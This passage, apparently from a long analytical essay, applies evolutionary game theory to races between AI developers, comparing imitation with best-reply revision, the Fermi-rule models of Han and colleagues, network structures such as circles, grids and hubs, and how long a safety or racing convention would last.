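
### A racer that hurts its rivals more than itself

When ten developers copy whoever earns more and the setback risk is 0.70, a single lapse into racing is enough to end safety. The lapse lowers the racer's payoff by 0.100 but lowers each careful rival's by 0.111, so the racer earns more than its rivals and they copy it.

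In general, a lone racer loses 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the payoff from mutual racing, and each of its rivals loses 1/(*N* − 1), so the harm to any one rival shrinks as the group grows. At a setback risk of 0.70, one lapse does not make racing look better if there are eleven or more developers. With six developers, one lapse makes racing look better at any setback risk below 0.73.

Developers that work out best replies don't make this error, so they stay careful after one lapse. After a second lapse, everyone would gain by switching. The eight careful developers would each get 0.80 by racing instead of 0.78, and the two racers would each get 0.89 by being careful instead of 0.85. Two lapses therefore end safety if the careful developers reconsider first, but not if the racers do. Eight careful moves end racing if the remaining racers reconsider first, and nine end it in any order.

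According to Sandholm's *Simple and Clever Decision Rules for a Model of Evolution* (1998), Stegeman and Rhode's *A Comment on "Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run Equilibria in Games"* (1996) showed that under Kandori, Mailath and Rob's imitative rule, a group can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one action is better whatever the others do. This can happen in the long race. At a setback risk of 0.72, a careful developer earns 1 against a careful rival and 0.60 against a racer, while a racer earns 0.67 and 0.56, so care is better in both cases. But if one of two careful developers lapses, it earns 0.67 and its rival earns 0.60. The rival copies it, and the two then earn 0.56 each instead of 1. If one of them tries caution again, it earns less than the other and goes back to racing. With four developers the problem disappears, because a single careful developer among three racers earns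 slightly more than they do.

Sandholm calls the imitative rule "simple" and proposes a "clever" one, under which a player compares its payoff with what it would earn if it alone switched. Under the clever rule, the risk-dominant convention is a long-run outcome at every group size, although in an even-numbered group the other convention can tie with it. These are the mistakes that can end each convention at a setback risk of 0.85:

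| Developers | Imitation: end racing / end safety | Best reply: end racing / end safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| 4 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| 5 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| 6 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| 10 | 4 / 7 | 3 / 7 |

Four developers would mostly race if they imitated each other and mostly be careful if they chose best replies. So for an industry of this size, how developers revise their strategies matters about as much as the payoffs.

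It is hard to know whether best reply or imitation describes AI developers better. Best reply requires a player to know the payoffs, the size of the group and what everyone is doing, and to work out the effect of its own switch. Imitation only requires it to see who is doing well. Developers can easily count their rivals, and each must know that its own move changes the race, which favours best reply. But they know little about the payoffs, above all about the setback risk, and a rival's growth is much easier to observe than the risk it is taking. A company judged by its market share also has a reason to care about relative success for its own sake. For such a company, a move that lowers its own payoff by 0.100 and every rival's by 0.111 isn't an error.

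### When two careful players happen to meet

Imitation can also favour the better convention. In Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1996 model, players copy the action with the higher average payoff, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, but each plays only one randomly chosen opponent per period. In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz outlines their proof that the payoff-dominant convention prevails if the group is large enough, even when the other convention is risk-dominant.

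Suppose everyone races at a setback risk of 0.70 and two developers turn careful by mistake. They will probably each meet a racer and earn nothing. But with probability 1/(*N* − 1) they meet each other, and then caution earns 1 on average and racing earns 0.45. Others copy them, and with more luck in the pairings, caution can spread to everyone. Two mistakes are therefore enough to end racing, however large the group is. The larger the group, the more mistakes it takes to end caution, because a few racers cannot lower the average payoff of many careful developers by much.

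Safety prevails only if the group is large enough. Miękisz proves that the risk-dominant action prevails if *N* is below (2*a* − *b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), which is 11 at a setback risk of 0.70. Below that threshold, a single lapse ends safety, for the same reason as before. From 12 to 20 developers (the model needs an even number), it takes two deviations to leave either convention, and from 22 onwards safety prevails. At a setback risk of 0.85, safety already prevails with six developers.

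These results assume that mistakes become vanishingly rare while the group stays the same size. If the mistake rate is fixed, however low, and the group keeps growing, the result changes again. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* (Miękisz, 2018) combines the two findings. Small groups follow the risk-dominant convention, medium-sized ones follow the payoff-dominant one, and very large ones return to the risk-dominant one. This is because the share of careful players who meet one another in a very large group is close to what chance predicts, so a few of them can't look successful for long enough to be copied widely. The return to the risk-dominant convention happens only if a few players revise at a time. If all revise at once, one lucky period converts everybody, and the payoff-dominant convention prevails in very large groups too.

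This kind of luck is probably rare among AI developers, because each one competes with all its main rivals at once. Each developer's results average over the whole field, as in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model. Developers would more closely resemble Robson and Vega-Redondo's players if they judged caution by a single prominent success, such as two careful laboratories winning a large contract together.

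### The method in most AI race models

Most evolutionary models of the AI race don't count mistakes at all. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, describe the usual method. One developer at a time compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen rival and copies the rival's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(π_rival − π_own))).

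Physicists know this formula as the Fermi function. The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 a developer copies a rival with probability 1/2, however well either is doing, and at very high β it copies only rivals that do better. In between, it sometimes copies a rival that does worse, so a single mistake can spread through the whole group by luck. The probability that a mistake spreads to the whole group is called the fixation probability.

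Suppose six developers are racing at a setback risk of 0.85, with payoffs scaled so that mutual safety is worth 1, and β = 10. If one becomes careful, it earns nothing while the others earn 0.27 each. A racer that compares itself with the careful developer copies it 6 per cent of the time, while the careful developer switches back to racing in 94 per cent of its comparisons with a racer. With two careful developers, racing is still about three times as likely to be copied as caution, but with three, careful developers earn more than racers. Overall, a lone careful developer has a 1.0 per cent chance of converting everyone, compared with 0.14 per cent for a lone racer among careful developers.

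The last assumption is that mistakes are so rare that each one has spread or died out before the next occurs. The group is then almost always uniform, and the time it spends at each convention is proportional to the chance that a lone newcomer brings it about. Here that gives 88 per cent for safety and 12 per cent for racing. For any two-action game, the odds of A against B are

*e*^(β[(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)*N*/2 − *a* + *d*]).

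The expression in square brackets is positive exactly when Kandori, Mailath and Rob's population condition holds. As *N* grows, its first term outweighs the rest, and the method reduces to risk dominance. Han and colleagues use this large-*N* version to draw the zones of the race game.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers with β = 1 and a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds. Mutual safety then gives a payoff of 51 per round, so β = 1 is strong selection. If developers can only be always safe or always unsafe, the share of time spent racing falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent as the setback risk rises by less than 0.001, at about 0.778. Han and colleagues find similar results with β at 0.1 and 10, but this is a weak test, since even at 0.1 the change takes place within a 0.01 range of setback risk. The number of developers makes more difference. With six instead of 100, the change comes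 at 0.83, so a race at a setback risk of 0.80 moves from the "compliance zone" to the "dilemma zone".

The method also depends on how payoffs affect copying. In the Moran process, which biologists use to model reproduction, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff. Antal and colleagues show that the population condition then holds only when selection is weak. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) analysed the long-run behaviour of this process for two-action games with rare mutations. In a very large group running the same short race under the Moran process, safety would need a setback risk of about 0.82 instead of 0.78, because a careful developer among racers earns almost nothing and is hardly ever copied.

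### Which limit comes first

In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, the share of time spent in one convention approaches 100 per cent as mistakes become rarer. In the Fermi model with a fixed β, the six developers spend 88 per cent of the time in one convention and 12 per cent in the other however rare mistakes become, so both conventions are stochastically stable by the strict definition. One convention's share approaches 100 per cent only if selection becomes very strong or the group very large, and the order in which these quantities go to their limits can change the result.

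With five developers and a setback risk of 0.85, the long-run outcome depends on whether mistakes become rare before or after selection becomes strong. If mistakes become rare first, the odds of safety are *e*^(0.0375β), where β is the strength of selection. These odds are 59 to 41 at β = 10 and grow without limit as β rises, so the share of time the group spends at the safe convention approaches 100%. If selection becomes strong first, nobody ever copies a worse performer, and it takes three mistakes to end either convention, so the group spends half its time at each.

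Group size matters most when developers want to do the opposite of their rivals, as they do at a setback risk of 0.60 if a ruined racer leaves the whole prize to its competitor. A large group that makes mistakes at a fixed rate stays near 55 per cent careful. But if mistakes become rare while the group stays small, random copying eventually leads every developer to the same choice, which lasts until the next mistake. With ten developers and β = 10, the method gives a group that is all careful 83 per cent of the time and all racing the other 17 per cent, even though any developer would prefer to switch in either state.

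Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, found that the standard imitative model's predictions depend on whether the mistake rate or the group size goes to its limit first. The dependence disappears if each action has at least one committed player who never gives it up, because there is then always someone to copy and the group cannot get stuck with everyone taking the same action. One laboratory that always tests and one that never does would be enough. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proves that the order of the small-noise and large-group limits makes no difference when players choose noisy best replies instead of copying each other.

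The assumption of rare mistakes is doubtful for AI developers. Antal and colleagues require a mistake rate far below 1/*N*², or far below 1 per cent for ten developers. A developer that skips its precautions once in fifty periods exceeds that limit. The population condition still shows which action is more common, but the group will often be mixed, and the percentages from the rare-mistake formula no longer apply.

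### Does cooperation work better in small groups?

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies the Fermi method to ethical guidelines for AI research, which are mostly voluntary. A population of 100 meets in random groups of up to 20. Each member starts with an endowment of 1 and can contribute a share *c* of it to follow a norm. If enough members of a group contribute, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. If too few do, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of the endowment with probability *r*. A tenth of all revisions are random, and β is 5.

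They conclude that cooperation does better in small groups, and advise aiming agreements at single laboratories or professional organisations instead of seeking one universal set of principles. Group size matters because a contribution makes a difference only when it brings the group up to the threshold. On average, contributing is worthwhile if *rm* times the chance of this happening exceeds *c*. Suppose *rm* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and half of each group must contribute. In groups of two, a member whose partner does not contribute is always decisive, so contributing is worthwhile as long as fewer than 80 per cent of the population contribute. In groups of 20, the chance of being the decisive tenth contributor is never above 18 per cent, so contributing is never worthwhile.

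A larger group tends to weaken selection for cooperation, but not always, contrary to what LaCroix and Mohseni state. The exceptions arise because thresholds round up to whole members. If 60 per cent must contribute, groups of four and groups of five both need three contributors. When 40 per cent of the population contribute, one member's contribution is decisive 29 per cent of the time in a group of four and 35 per cent of the time in a group of five. The formula for average payoffs in their appendix also omits a division by each strategy's share of the population. This slip probably affects only the text, because the formula as printed could not produce the results they report, such as universal defection as the only stable outcome.

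A bigger difficulty for frontier developers is that cooperation in this model spreads through comparison between groups. Within any group, a member that does not contribute always earns *c* more than one that does. Contributors do better on average only because they are more often in groups that succeed, and this advantage appears only when there are many groups. Six developers that all compete with one another form a single group. If they need three contributors and copy whoever earns most, contributions disappear, because free riders always earn 0.1 more. If they choose best replies, three contributors can keep contributing, because each would save 0.1 by stopping but lose 0.5.

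The model also assumes that a group's failure hurts only that group. Dividing six developers into three pairs would make each contribution more decisive only under that assumption. If a careless pair could still win the whole market, or cause an accident that damaged all six, each developer's outcome would still depend on all six. The advice therefore suits a safety convention among the companies less well than norms inside a company or a professional body, where members can see other groups succeed and a failure stays mostly local.

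## Who competes with and watches whom

Nearly all the groups so far have been well mixed, meaning every developer deals equally with every other. Real firms compete hardest with those that sell to the same customers, and they may watch companies they don't compete with. These links affect how easily a convention breaks down and sometimes which convention prevails.

### Developers on a circle

In large well-mixed groups, history largely determines behaviour, because players hardly ever make enough mistakes at once to overturn a convention. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that long-run selection becomes more plausible when each player deals with only a few neighbours. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, works through the argument for players on a circle.

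Suppose 20 developers form a circle and each competes only with its two neighbours. At a setback risk of 0.85, a developer with one careful and one racing neighbour averages a payoff of 0.50 by being careful and 0.34 by racing, so one careful neighbour is enough to make caution the best reply. In any such game, one neighbour playing the risk-dominant action is enough to make that action the best reply, because it is by definition the better choice against someone equally likely to choose either action.

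Twenty developers in a circle all race until developers 10 and 11 turn careful by mistake. In the next period, developers 9 and 12 each have one careful neighbour and switch, while 10 and 11 keep each other careful. Two more developers switch in each later period, so all 20 are careful nine periods after the mistakes. A circle of 1,000 would take 499 periods but need no more mistakes. If developers reconsider at different times, one mistake can be enough, since developer 9 may switch before developer 10 has gone back to racing.

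Racing does not spread this way at a setback risk of 0.85. A row of racers shrinks from both ends, because the racer at each end has a careful neighbour. Safety recovers as long as two adjacent developers remain careful, so at least every second developer must lapse to end it. These are the mistakes that can end each convention when developers choose best replies:

| Developers | Well mixed: end racing / end safety | Circle: end racing / end safety |
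|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| 20 | 6 / 14 | 1 / 10 |
| 1,000 | 291 / 709 | 1 / 500 |

Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, concludes that only models with local interaction give credible predictions that do not depend on a group's past, because in those models the wait for the risk-dominant convention hardly changes with the number of players.

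Local links speed up the spread of racing just as readily when racing is risk-dominant. At a setback risk of 0.70, a developer with one careful and one racing neighbour earns 0.50 by being careful and 0.675 by racing. A single lapse can then end safety among 1,000 developers on a circle, while it takes 182 lapses in a well-mixed group.

If each player deals with the *k* nearest players on either side, *k* adjacent adopters are enough for the risk-dominant action to spread. Weidenholzer shows that this action is the long-run convention if the group has more than (*k* + 1)² members. For *k* = 2 that means more than nine members, so the result does not cover six developers that each compete with four of the other five, a group that is nearly well mixed.

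On a large circle, the long-run convention also depends less on which mistakes developers make. Suppose careful developers lapse with probability ε and racers try caution with the smaller probability ε^α. Among 20 well-mixed developers at a setback risk of 0.85, racing becomes the long-run convention once α passes 2.3. On the circle, α would have to pass 10, and this threshold rises with the number of developers. Weidenholzer credits the general argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. Attacks on rivals' systems, which could make racing the long-run convention in a well-mixed group, also have less effect on the circle. One attack drives the attacker's two neighbours into racing, but the careful developers beyond them stay careful and the racing dies out.

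With three actions, however, players on a circle can settle on a different convention. In Young's game of Low, Middle and High, a well-mixed group settles on Middle. On a circle, a player with one High and one Middle neighbour earns 6.5 by playing High and 6 by playing Middle, so High spreads and becomes the long-run convention. Whether strict precautions prevail over half measures may depend on who competes with whom.

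Two laboratory experiments support the claim about risk dominance. Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, had people play a three-player coordination game repeatedly. Those in fixed groups soon reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours on a circle ended up at the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports the same contrast and no long-run effect of neighbourhood size on the circle.

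### How far an action can spread without more mistakes

A circle is unusually favourable to the spread of an action. *Contagion* (Morris 2000) considers any network of infinitely many players, each with a limited number of neighbours. A network's contagion threshold is the highest critical share at which an action can spread from a finite group to everyone by best reply alone.

| Network | Contagion threshold |
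|---|---|
| Line, with one neighbour on each side | 1/2 |
| Grid, with four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| Grid, with eight neighbours each (including diagonals) | 3/8 |
| Chain of regions with three players each, all linked within a region and each linked to one player in either adjacent region | 1/4 |
| Hierarchy, with three subordinates each | 1/4 |

At a setback risk of 0.85, the critical share for caution is 29 per cent. A small group of careful developers could therefore convert everyone on the line or the eight-neighbour grid, but not on the other three networks. At 0.90, the critical share is 18 per cent, and caution could spread across all five networks.

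The threshold cannot exceed one half. If an action requires more than half of a player's neighbours to have adopted it, each new adopter has more links to earlier adopters than to non-adopters. Each adoption therefore reduces the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. For example, when a player with three adopters among its four neighbours adopts, three such links disappear and one is added, so the number falls by two. Since this number starts finite and falls with each adoption, the spread must stop after finitely many steps. A convention that is better for everyone but risk-dominated therefore cannot take over a large network in this way.

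Close-knit groups can block the spread of an action. If caution has a critical share of 29 per cent, a group of racers keeps racing as long as each member has more than 71 per cent of its links inside the group. Different conventions can then persist in one network.

Morris also shows that an action spreads easily, with a threshold close to one half, if two conditions hold. Players' neighbours must tend to be neighbours of each other, so that the number of players within *n* steps grows slowly, and the network must look roughly alike in all directions. The hierarchy fails the first condition because each step down reaches three times as many players. A disease would spread quickly through it because one contact is enough to pass it on, but a convention needs several adopters around the same player, and spreading quickly scatters adopters among players who have little to do with one another.

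These thresholds assume that the adopters start in one finite group. *Interactive contagion* shows that if the starting adopters are scattered at random, a large enough population linked to its nearest neighbours ends up at the risk-dominant convention. On the four-neighbour grid, scattered adopters can therefore spread the risk-dominant convention in cases where a single cluster cannot.

### Radius and coradius

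A network may have a huge number of resting states, which makes it impractical to draw every tree between conventions. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) summarises a shortcut from Ellison's 2000 paper. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the group out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number needed to reach the convention from the hardest starting state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the long-run outcome. For safety on the circle of 20 developers at a setback risk of 0.85, the radius is 10 and the coradius is 1, so safety is the long-run outcome.

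The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Ellison refines it for changes that happen in small steps. For example, 100 developers might sit on a ten-by-ten grid whose opposite edges are joined, so that each has four rivals. At a setback risk of 0.85, a racer turns careful once two of its rivals are careful. If two developers that touch at a corner turn careful by mistake, the two that border both of them follow, and the four then keep one another careful. One more mistake beside this block adds two more careful developers. The whole grid can turn careful this way after 16 mistakes, but no more than two need to happen at once, because each enlarged block lasts until the next mistake.

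Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of each resting state along the way, since the group can wait there for the next mistake. On this grid the modified coradius is at most 2, while ending safety takes at least 10 mistakes. Safety is therefore the long-run convention, although it does not spread by itself here, unlike on the circle.

### When the network matters less

Convergence can also be fast among groups with no links to one another. Morris reports that Young's 1998 work proved this when every player belongs to some small close-knit group. At a setback risk of 0.85, a single mistake can switch a group of four developers from racing to being careful. A thousand developers in 250 such groups would become careful one group at a time, and the typical group's wait would not depend on the number of groups.

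The network also matters less when mistakes are common. Results in which it is decisive usually assume mistakes so rare that a large well-mixed group stays in the wrong convention almost indefinitely. Under logit choice, a mistake is less likely the more it lowers a developer's payoff, and racing stops being a resting point in such a group once mistakes pass a certain rate. At a setback risk of 0.85, this happens when a developer whose rivals all race tries caution more than about 3.4 per cent of the time. The few careful developers then make caution attractive enough to bring in more, and the group drifts to safety however large it is.

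The corresponding limit for safety at a setback risk of 0.70 is lower, at about 1.7 per cent. If developers among careful rivals lapse more often than that, a large careful group drifts into racing. Two results that seem to disagree about whether networks matter can therefore both be right, if one assumes vanishingly rare mistakes and the other assumes a fixed rate above such a limit.

### Watching more than direct rivals

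Local links favour the risk-dominant convention when players choose best replies. The better convention can prevail if players imitate and can observe others beyond their direct rivals. In a 2008 model by Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, each player copies whoever earned the most among those it observes.

On the same circle, with a setback risk of 0.70, racing is risk-dominant, and each developer's payoff is the sum of what it earns from its two rivals. If three adjacent developers turn careful by mistake, the middle one earns 2 and the two outer ones earn 1 each. The racers next to them earn 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and racers further away earn 0.9.

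A racer next to a group of three careful developers earns 1.35. If it can see only its direct rivals, it finds nobody earning more and keeps racing. If it can see one place further, it sees the middle developer of the group earning 2 and becomes careful. The group then grows to five, then to seven, until everyone is careful. Ending safety requires a lapse in every block of three, so about a third of the developers must lapse. Safety is therefore the long-run convention on any circle of more than nine. This holds at any setback risk above 0.67, because nobody can then earn more than a careful developer whose rivals are all careful.

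If each developer has two rivals on each side and the setback risk is 0.70, four adjacent careful developers can convert the rest even when developers see only their direct rivals. This is because the two in the middle earn 3 each, while the best-placed racer earns 2.7.

However, developers would have to see average payoffs, and they see only how firms have done so far. A racer that has not yet suffered a setback earns 3 from a race against a careful rival, far more than the average of 0.9. If setbacks come late, firms that watch many others will mostly see successful racers and copy them.

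### Choosing whom to deal with

Players who can leave a group with a worse convention also tend to reach the better one. Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, models several towns that each start with a different convention. Players occasionally reconsider both their town and their action, and choose the combination with the highest payoff. At a setback risk of 0.70, a developer in a racing town earns 0.45. It could earn 0.9 by racing in the careful town and 1 by being careful there, so it moves and becomes careful. Oechssler proves that in coordination games everyone ends up with an efficient convention, even if no one makes mistakes.

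This works only if the towns are fairly separate. If half the developers start in each town, a newcomer to the careful town does best by being careful only if at least 82 per cent of its competition takes place within that town. With more outside competition, newcomers would race and undo the town's careful convention.

Jeffrey Ely's *Local Conventions* allows for mistakes and similarly finds that only efficient strategies survive when players choose their location and action together. Weidenholzer describes a version with two locations. If all the developers are racing in one location, and a single developer moves to the empty one by mistake and is careful there, all the others will follow.

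Limits on movement weaken the result. In a variant by Anwar, each location has a limited capacity. Under the payoffs for a setback risk of 0.70, safety prevails in one location and racing in the other if each has room for more than 82 per cent of the players, and everyone races if there is less room.

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, players choose individual partners, and each link a player forms reduces its payoff by a set amount. When this deduction is small, all players link to each other, and the risk-dominant convention prevails as in a well-mixed group. When it is large, careful players stop forming links to racers because they earn nothing from them. At a setback risk of 0.70, safety becomes the long-run convention in a large group once the deduction exceeds 0.35, about a third of what two careful developers each earn from a race.

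AI developers cannot choose their rivals, though. A careful laboratory can refuse to share data or staff with a racing one, but it cannot avoid competing with it for customers unless it leaves the market and gives up the prize. The towns in these models therefore correspond best to markets that racers cannot easily enter. If hospitals bought only from developers with a record of thorough testing, for example, careful firms could sell to them without competing against racers.

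Suppliers and evaluators have more freedom than rivals to choose which developers they deal with. A chip maker with more orders than it can fill could favour careful developers, which would raise the payoff from caution. Staudigl and Weidenholzer found that the payoff-dominant convention does better when players can keep only a few links, because each link to a poor partner then displaces a link to a better one.

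### A thousand developers and their hubs

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the race game on networks. Each developer starts with one of two randomly assigned strategies, always safe or always unsafe, and plays against every neighbour. Developers then copy neighbours by the Fermi rule, with the same prize and strength of selection as in Han and colleagues' simulations.

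The networks are a well-mixed group of 100 players, a square grid of 1,024, and scale-free networks of 1,000. In a scale-free network, most players have few links and a handful, called hubs, have very many. The scale-free networks average four links per player, the same as the grid. Cimpeanu and colleagues built some of them by having newcomers prefer to link to players that already have many links, and others by having each newcomer link to both ends of an existing link, which creates many triangles.

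In the short race, the grid and the well-mixed group gave almost the same results. Unsafe play in the dilemma zone was clearly less common in both kinds of scale-free network, especially the one with many triangles. The improvement was partial, and Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulation for the short race. In the long race, scale-free networks produced more unsafe play. This benefited developers where the risk was low, but in some cases unsafe play continued where mutual safety would have given them higher payoffs.

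The effect in the short race comes from adding up payoffs across links. At a setback risk of 0.50, a hub with 40 careful neighbours earns 40 if it is careful and 60 if it races. Its neighbours then copy it, and its payoff falls to 30. Another hub that stayed careful among careful neighbours still earns 40, so the racing hub may copy it and turn careful again. A racer with only two links can never earn more than 3, so a hub is unlikely to copy it.

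Hubs are therefore a natural target for regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some players permanently careful, starting with those that had the most links. In the short race at a setback risk of 0.50, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play among the other players. In the long race, making only the largest hub permanently careful was usually enough to make all 1,000 players careful, even where they would have earned more by racing. In a well-mixed group, making a tenth of the players permanently careful had very little effect.

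The result depends on assumptions that fit frontier AI poorly. In the model, each link is a separate race with its own prize, so a developer with 40 rivals can win 40 prizes. If all developers compete for a single prize, having more rivals does not let a developer win more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of links, the results were close to those for the grid and the well-mixed group.

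The result also depends on players imitating. At a setback risk of 0.50 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so developers that worked out their best replies would race on any network, including those with hubs. The simulations start from a random state and include no continuing mistakes that could overturn the result, so they do not show which outcome is stochastically stable.

Six firms are too few to form a scale-free network in any useful sense. In a scale-free network of 1,000 players, the largest hub typically has about 60 links while many players have two, but among six firms none can have more than five. The closest equivalent might be one firm that competes with all five others, each of which also competes with two of the rest.

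A hub in such a small group can even be harmful. Suppose the setback risk is 0.85, and each of these six firms adds up its payoffs and copies neighbours that earn more. If the central firm lapses, it earns 2.25 and its careful neighbours earn 2 each, so they may all copy it. The central firm has no second, still careful hub to copy in turn. So one lapse can end safety, whereas ending racing takes at least two careful moves. If all six competed equally, ending safety would take four lapses and ending racing three careful moves, so adding a hub changes the long-run convention from safety to racing.

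### The links between real developers

Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the network of AI developers looks like. Developers also form several networks, since the firms a developer competes with, buys from and learns about need not be the same.

The leading general-purpose developers sell to many of the same customers, so their competition is probably close to well mixed. Neither safety nor racing would then gain much from the neighbour-to-neighbour spread that occurs on a circle. Smaller firms with specialised products have fewer direct rivals, and a practice could spread among them this way.

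Evaluators that test models for several developers, and staff who move between firms, spread information further than competition does. In the model by Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, such information helps the better convention only if it concerns payoffs. A researcher who changes jobs can describe how the old employer tested its models, and perhaps the near misses that never became public. Near misses are especially useful to know about because they are evidence of some of the risk that doesn't appear in a successful racer's sales figures. But a shared evaluator that lowered its standards could make several developers less careful at once.

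American and Chinese developers may form separate clusters. Suppose there are four in each country, and each competes equally with the three others at home and with one abroad. If one cluster is careful and the other races, what happens next depends on the setback risk:

| Setback risk | Result if developers choose best replies |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.71 | Racing spreads to the careful cluster |
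| About 0.71 to 0.87 | Each cluster keeps its own convention |
| Above about 0.87 | Caution spreads to the racing cluster |

Foreign competition makes up a quarter of the total here, and the result depends on that share. At a setback risk of 0.70, a careful cluster stays careful only if foreign developers that race account for less than 18 per cent of its competition. At 0.85, it stays careful as long as they account for less than 71 per cent, and a racing cluster becomes careful on its own once careful foreign developers account for more than 29 per cent of its competition. More competition between the two countries would therefore help safety at 0.85 and hurt it at 0.70.

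Mistakes in one country can also affect developers in the other. If both clusters are racing and the setback risk is 0.85, racing can end in both countries after one developer in each makes a careful move by mistake, provided the two are not direct rivals. Each of these developers has a domestic competitor that also competes with the other one. That competitor now faces two careful rivals out of four, which is enough to make it careful too. If all eight developers competed equally with one another, ending racing would take three careful moves.

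## How long selection takes

A stationary distribution does not determine how soon a group will change its convention. If the ball has a daily chance of escape of 1/10 from the shallow valley and 1/100 from the deep one, it spends 9 per cent of its time in the shallow valley and takes ten days on average to leave it. If the chances are 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, it still spends 9 per cent of its time there, but takes ten thousand days on average to leave.

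Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, divide time into four spans. In the short run a group hardly moves from where it started, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium, but its starting point determines which one. In the "ultralong run", random shocks move it between equilibria often enough that history no longer matters. Stochastic stability describes this last span.

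### One over the probability

If something has probability *P* of happening in each period, it takes 1/*P* periods on average. Suppose a convention breaks down when at least *k* of *N* players make a mistake in the same period, and each errs independently with probability ε. The probability of a breakdown is then

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *h*) ε^*h* (1 − ε)^(*N* − *h*), summed from *h* = *k* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose *h* players out of *N*. In the dormitory, four mistakes out of ten end the worse convention. At a mistake rate of 10 per cent, exactly four students err in 1.12 per cent of periods, five in 0.15 per cent and six or more in about 0.01 per cent. These add up to 1.28 per cent, so the worse convention lasts about 78 periods.

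In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's table for the same mistake rate, the better convention lasts about 110,000 periods. With forty students, the worse one lasts about 54,000 periods and the better one 3 × 10^17. Adding students increases the better convention's advantage, but it also increases the time they can expect to spend stuck in the worse one.

The same formula gives the waits for developers in the short race, if they copy whoever earns more:

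| Developers and setback risk | Convention | Mistakes that end it | Average wait at 10% mistakes | Average wait at 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, 0.85 | Racing | 3 | 63 periods | 51,000 |
| Six, 0.85 | Safety | 4 | 790 | 6.8 million |
| Ten, 0.85 | Racing | 4 | 78 | 500,000 |
| Ten, 0.85 | Safety | 7 | 110,000 | 860 billion |
| Ten, 0.70 | Racing | 10 | 10 billion | 10^20 |
| Ten, 0.70 | Safety | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |

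Making mistakes ten times rarer multiplies the wait by roughly ten for each mistake that must happen at the same time. When one mistake is enough, the wait grows only from between one and two periods to about ten. When four must coincide, it grows several thousandfold. Binmore and Samuelson cite Ellison's example of a larger group, with 100 players of whom 33 must err, where halving the mistake rate makes convergence more than 8 billion times slower.

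The waits also depend on the revision rule. If the six developers at 0.85 chose best replies instead of imitating, two careful moves could end racing, and racing would last about nine periods instead of 63 at a 10 per cent mistake rate.

These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. A convention with an average life of 63 periods has an even chance of ending within 43 periods.

### What a period is

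In the model, a period is the time in which developers see what their rivals did and can respond. The time between model releases is one candidate for its length. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 33 and 44 days respectively. Ten Chinese developers together released at least 28, or about one each every three months. Customers switch models almost as quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for a model in use, based on data from the cloud platform Vercel.

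If each period lasts six weeks, six developers with a setback risk of 0.85 and a 10 per cent mistake rate would race for about seven years before turning careful, and would then stay careful for about 90. A written safety policy changes more slowly, perhaps once a year, and with yearly periods the developers would race for 63 years and stay careful for 790. At a 1 per cent mistake rate, racing would last about 5,900 years even with six-week periods.

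Faster releases shorten these waits only if each release carries its own chance of error. Anthropic and OpenAI together went from one new model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026, according to 新智元. If developers err in a fixed share of releases, this fourfold increase in pace cuts every wait to a quarter as many years. But if they err a fixed number of times a year, for instance when the leadership changes, shorter periods make it less likely that several errors coincide. Suppose each of the six developers errs once in ten years. Racing then lasts 63 years with yearly periods, but about 3,900 years with six-week periods, because a developer that tries caution gives up before others join it.

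Releases tend to bunch, which makes lapses more likely to overlap. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), citing the American broadcaster CNBC, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released or updated models in one week of September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the pace partly to everyone being back from their summer holidays.

### When the race ends first

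Forecasts of when AI will match human experts at most work range from a few years to several decades. If the race ends then, it might last three years, which is 26 periods of six weeks, or 25 years, which is 217. The chance that a convention breaks down at least once in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*:

| Starting convention | 10% mistakes, 3 years | 10% mistakes, 25 years | 1% mistakes, 3 years | 1% mistakes, 25 years |
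|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, six developers at 0.85 | 34% | 97% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
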